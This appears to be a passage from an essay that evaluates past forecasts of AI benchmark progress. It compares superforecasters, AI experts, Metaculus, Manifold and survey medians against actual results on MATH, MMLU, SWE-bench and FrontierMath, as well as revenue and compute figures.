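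Steinhardt published the reasoning behind his two medians, so readers can also check about a dozen smaller claims. For example, he gave a 20% chance that better ways of looking up facts would contribute to the MMLU record, and they didn't. Someone who had arrived at 73% on MATH by luck would probably have gotten more of these claims wrong. But the claims aren't independent tests, since GPT-4 settled most of them at once. Steinhardt also graded them himself after he knew the answer, when it's easy to find a breakdown of the gains that adds up.

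A forecaster can reduce that problem by predicting outcomes that can be measured. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of how well it would do on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The company based them on models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, which gave six tests of the method from a single model. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

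Only one item on Steinhardt's MATH list was tested that cleanly, and it contributed nothing to the official result. Lightman and colleagues built a checker that beat majority vote by 8.6 points on the same solutions, but Steinhardt excluded its score. He had guessed 8 points, though he had doubted that anyone would build a good checker for problems as varied as MATH's.

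## Did later results bear out the 2023 verdict?

Later results support most of Steinhardt's ranking. The XPT's AI experts forecast AI benchmarks better than its superforecasters, and the 2021 Hypermind crowd looks even worse than it did in 2023. Steinhardt's MATH forecast for 2024 was probably too low, but the result was within his range. It is less clear that forecasters generally underpredict AI progress. They often have, but in several later contests the typical forecast was about right or too high.

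### The tournament's AI questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. Four of these were about how well AI systems would do on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (a reading-comprehension test), and the International Mathematical Olympiad (a contest for top high-school students). In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reported how much probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

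| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The benchmark figures are presumably the probability each group gave to a score at least as high as the real one, since any exact score is very unlikely. Unbiased forecasts would average about 50% on this measure. If the four outcomes were unrelated, well-calibrated forecasters would average 24.6% or less about one time in 25, and 9.7% or less about one time in a thousand. But the same advances in language models were behind all four, so the evidence of bias is weaker than those odds suggest. The evidence for a difference between the groups is stronger, because the experts gave every outcome more than twice the probability that the superforecasters did.

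Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts did better on AI, but on climate technology they were too optimistic, even more than the superforecasters were. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

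In both AI and climate technology, the field's experts expected faster progress than generalists did. The AI experts were more accurate than the generalists, but the climate experts were less accurate. Some of the AI experts' success may therefore have come from enthusiasm for their own field.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the medians didn't beat trend extrapolation. The institute attributes this to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen, which simple formulas predict well.

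MATH scores were harder to predict with formulas. A July 2022 forecast that the score would stay the same until the following June would have been 19 points too low. Steinhardt's straight trend line, before he adjusted it for a slowdown, would have been 15 points too high.

The institute had also hoped that forecasters' short-run accuracy would help show whose views on existential risk to trust, but it found almost no correlation between that accuracy and those views.

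### MATH and MMLU after 2023

Metaculus closed its versions of Steinhardt's MATH and MMLU questions to forecasts on 29 June 2025 but had still not resolved them that autumn. Without those resolutions, anyone scoring the forecasts for 2024 and 2025 has to choose which results to use.

The XPT figures allow a rough estimate for MATH in 2024. The experts' median was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%, so 45% of their probability lay between those scores. They gave a 21.4% chance to a score at least as high as the actual one. If they spread their probability evenly, the actual score was about

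80 + ((50 − 21.4) / 45) × 15 ≈ 89.5%

That is close to Metaculus users' August 2023 median of 88.9%. It is higher than Steinhardt's median of 80.7%, but only at about the 74th percentile of his forecast. The estimate assumes that the institute combined the experts' forecasts the same way for both sets of figures, which it may not have done.

A similar argument works for MMLU. In August 2023, Metaculus users saw an even chance of a score above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, which must therefore have been near the Metaculus median of 90.2%. The superforecasters gave the actual result a 7.2% chance, so the result was probably just under 90%. Metaculus users again appear to have been almost right, helped by an extra year of information.

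Barnett's question provides a firmer number for MATH, having resolved at 94.8% at the start of 2025. That was half a year after the target date for Steinhardt's forecast, so it is a harsher test than a result from the target date would be. Even so, 94.8% is below his 95th percentile of 97.5%, and falls at around the 88th percentile if he spread his probability evenly above the median.

The Hypermind crowd of 2021 had predicted a best score of 52% for mid-2025. Six months before then, the best score was already 43 points higher. Developers often report MATH results on a sample of 500 problems instead of the full 5,000, but at this level the sampling error is only about one point, far too small to explain the gap.

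### The case that forecasters are always too low

In 2023, Ajeya Cotra, then a grantmaker who worked on AI, argued on the blog Planned Obsolescence that language models had surprised machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and most other people, and she expected more surprises. Her main evidence was the Hypermind crowd's misses in 2022. She also pointed out that the researchers who built MATH had seen scores rise very slowly as models grew, and had concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as bigger models.

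Cotra also cited surveys that Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016 and 2022. In the second survey, a few months before ChatGPT came out, machine-learning experts thought AI was years away from being able to write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could soon do it.

She also thought forecasters' spending estimates were far too low. Both groups in the XPT expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million, while she expected a run to cost more than $1 billion by 2025. A reader who looked up the details found that the experts had initially given much higher forecasts, then lowered them after discussion.

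Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Cotra called the Hypermind forecasters superforecasters, but Steinhardt came to think they weren't very good at AI questions. Experts in the 2016 survey were reasonably well calibrated overall, though language progressed faster than they expected and games and robotics more slowly. The survey is therefore better evidence that experts underestimate language models than that they underestimate AI in general.

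Prieto's analysis of Metaculus questions supports the same conclusion. Over all 69 questions, the results were spread about evenly across the percentiles of the forecasts, so he found no sign of bias.

When he split the questions by topic, he found errors that had cancelled out in the overall results. Benchmark scores came in higher than forecast, while computing power and the number of research papers came in lower. Economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly lower, but chance could explain the difference.

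Prieto doubted that all of these topics were good measures of AI progress. Some of the computing questions concerned a list of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on when conferences have their deadlines, so overpredicting those is weak evidence about AI. The benchmark misses are more relevant, and Prieto found that none of the biggest surprises was a near miss like Minerva, which came out on the day of the deadline.

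### Forecasts for 2025

For 2025, the typical forecast in at least one large survey was much better. AI Digest, a website about AI trends, collected predictions from 421 people around the end of 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later compared their medians with the results:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
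| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

RE-Bench scores are not percentages. The starting code gets 0 and a strong human solution gets 1, so a system can score above 1.

Two median forecasts were almost exact and one was seven points too high. The OSWorld forecast was nearly 13 points too low, though Epoch AI described it as fairly close before correcting the result from 66.3% to 72.6%. Cybench was the clearest miss, at 20 points. Some respondents had called the benchmark hard without extending the trend in its scores. Many also thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because such scores might invite scrutiny.

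The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast involved some luck, because early and late respondents made errors in opposite directions that cancelled out when their forecasts were combined. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was around 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and around 10% too high among those who answered afterwards.

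Other people overreacted more. In February 2025, 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median forecast of 65.7%, and even their lower quartile, 52%, was well above the result.

Cotra came third in the survey. Her forecasts, registered about a week before the o3 announcement, were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. In a January 2026 review on Planned Obsolescence, she noted that she had overestimated benchmark progress and underestimated practical use, the reverse of the usual story. She had expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of about $17 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was about $30.5 billion.

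The survey's median was similar, at $16 billion. Part of the error came from the survey form, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on old data for OpenAI. Epoch AI put the true figure at about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

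These results seem to show that forecasters had learned from 2022, but the respondents were an unusual group. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. In 2021, such people would probably have predicted higher MATH scores than Hypermind's forecasters did. Within the group, though, those who expected human-level AI soonest were no better at predicting benchmark results than the rest.

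Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys a broader panel that includes AI scientists, economists and people in industry. The panel's forecasts were too low again in late 2025. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast scores of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

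That miss is smaller than it sounds. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The median forecast for 2026 amounted to about two. Four earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total, so a forecaster could have seen that more were within reach.

The experts on this panel are no longer always more bullish than the superforecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey in April and May 2026, the median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert expected this by 2030. Steinhardt's ranking of the two groups may not hold for the next round of questions.

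The accuracy of a forecast depends as much on the benchmark as on who makes the forecast. The 2021 crowd's first MATH forecast was 12.7%, so the result could have been up to 87 points higher. A forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified can't be more than 12 points too low, but it can be far too high. Most of the large underpredictions will therefore come from new benchmarks on which AI systems still do badly. The time span matters too, since the 2021 crowd was forecasting up to four years ahead and AI Digest's respondents only one.

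### FrontierMath Tier 4

Forecasts for 2026 again seem to have been far too low on a benchmark of this kind. FrontierMath's hardest section, Tier 4, came out in the summer of 2025, when the best model scored 6.25%. Forecasters did well at first. That October, in *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, users of Manifold, a play-money betting site, put half their probability on a score between 10% and 20% by the end of the year. The best score on 21 December was 18.8%.

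Forecasters did much worse on 2026. In February of that year, the probabilities on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* implied a median forecast of about 64% for the end of the year, with a 13% chance of 80% or more. By May the best score had reached 42% and the median forecast had risen to about 68%, but Manifold users still gave only a 16% chance to 80% or more. By about mid-June, traders on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* put that chance at 98.9%.

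Better models may not explain the whole change. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an update on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A model can lose marks for a correct solution if the official answer is wrong, so the earlier scores may have been too low. People placed their bets in May, before Epoch AI corrected the test.

Not all of these forecasts will be scored. Metaculus annulled the Tier 4 part of its *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, which covered the period before September 2026. AI Digest's survey for 2026, described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, included Tier 4. It closed to entries on 25 January, and its questions run until the end of December.

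Cotra also concluded in 2026 that her forecasts were too low. In January she predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would have a time horizon of 24 hours, meaning that it would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert that long. The best measured time horizon at that point was just under five hours. By March, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called her software forecasts much too conservative.

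She had also doubted that an AI could write a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference by the end of 2026. That summer, after AI systems had proved dozens of obscure theorems, she decided this forecast had clearly failed. When she checked properly for Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she found the question more ambiguous than she had assumed.

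Forecasters can even underestimate one kind of progress while overestimating another. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published a scenario called AI 2027 in which AI systems take over AI research. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group wrote that AI coding agents had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. It also estimated that events overall were moving at only about 65% of the scenario's pace.
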